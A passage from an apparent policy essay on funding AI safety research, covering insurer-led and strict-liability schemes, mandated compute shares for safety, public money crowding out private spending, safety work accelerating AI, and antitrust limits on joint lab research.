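He also accepted that insurers would not fund entirely new, speculative ways of building AI that had no bearing on their customers' existing products. He expected more money for tests of dangerous capabilities, methods for controlling untrustworthy AI agents, and possibly interpretability. These are mostly general-purpose tools, so the limitation affects them less than it affects research on AI that is safe by design, which would still need public grants.

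Under a negligence rule, a company generally has to pay only if it was less careful than the rest of its industry. A monopoly insurer could then keep claims low by keeping the whole industry's standards low, and would have less reason to fund research that might raise them. Trout therefore preferred strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

Evidence from the nuclear industry is mixed. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers who inspect plants, and it charges less for safer ones, but it was already insuring plant operators at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Trout took this as a sign that mutuals work better than insurers owned by investors, although the mutual in his comparison also had INPO's help.

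Insurers would also struggle to set prices because they have almost no record of AI catastrophes. Trout replied that insurers could demand particular safeguards without knowing the exact risk, and could base prices on the size of a company's operations. His case studies suggest that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they recognise but can't measure precisely, such as nuclear accidents. They did badly with dangers they had not considered, such as the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001.

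### A minimum share for safety

A government could instead require each lab to devote a minimum share of its computing power to safety. In Gan's model of three racing labs, if every lab had to double its safety share from 5% to 10%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 67.5%. The labs in the model would also speed up, raising capability research from 50% to 59% of their computing power, and both increases would reduce the computing power left for customers.

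These figures hold only if companies do extra safety work, but a company could also meet the requirement by relabelling work it already does. Counting work that helps safety and capability equally could lift a lab from 6% to 16%, as in the earlier example, without any new experiments. Even under a narrower definition, the lab could still move money from shared tools to its own chatbot filters.

A rule that made each lab pay a share of its computing budget into an outside fund for shared tools would be harder to game than one that let labs spend the money themselves. A lab that controls the spending could rename an existing project to make it count, but an outside fund could check whether the lab had paid. The payment would be a tax on AI development, and the labs would probably oppose it more strongly.

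### When public money replaces private money

A company may cut its own spending on a tool when the government starts paying for it. In the worked example of the two gaps, the firm spends $4 million without help, and the best total is $99 million. The government can fund an outside institute or pay a fixed share of the firm's costs.

| Form of support | Public money ($ million) | Firm's own money ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
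|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Small grant to an institute | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Half of the firm's costs | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Large grant to an institute | 94 | 0 | 94 |
| 95% of the firm's costs | 94 | 5 | 99 |

The small grant barely raises total spending because the firm cuts its own spending by nearly as much as the government adds. The large grant also replaces the firm's $4 million, but that is little compared with the $94 million of public money. A firm can't cut more than it was spending, so this objection to grants is weakest for the tools that firms neglect most.

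If a funder covers part of a firm's costs, the firm still spends its own money on the project, but it has a reason to relabel other work as safety. A tax credit for alignment research, which Fox mentioned as an alternative to direct funding, would have the same problem. Governments could reduce it by giving credits only for tools that a company releases for others to use.

OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution to the Alignment Project shows that public funds can attract private money. Total safety spending may have risen by less than that, because OpenAI might otherwise have spent some of the money on its own safety research.

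### When safety work speeds up AI

Safety research can make models more useful, as research on human feedback did, and it can lead labs to speed up, as in Gan's model of an AI race. Most of the safety benefit remained in Gan's model even after labs sped up, so this effect is a reason to expect less from each dollar of funding, but not to stop funding the research.

The risk differs between policies. Upadhyay and colleagues list faster AI progress among the benefits of releasing small models, but anyone worried about a race would consider it a drawback. A funder could instead favour tools that mainly help defenders. Thinking Machines Lab invites research on whether developers can train a model to get better at finding and fixing security flaws without getting much better at exploiting them. It is still unclear how often developers can separate these two skills.

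### Competition law

Companies that plan research together can break competition law, because rivals may use the same meetings to fix prices or agree not to compete. According to Gan, US Department of Justice guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying joint research and standard-setting, which means weighing an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal. Joint safety research is therefore possible, but companies can't be sure in advance that a particular project is lawful. Gan cited a law firm's warning that even the regular meetings under the White House accord might raise antitrust concerns.

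Governments could reduce this uncertainty by approving joint safety work in advance. Trout argued that a compulsory mutual would also reduce it, because the government's backing would protect the labs from antitrust claims over safety practices.

Regulators would still have good reason to review the labs' joint plans, because d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model suggests that joint planning can reduce research whose results would not leak to rivals. Regulators could approve joint work on evaluation software more readily than an agreement about methods that each lab could keep to itself.
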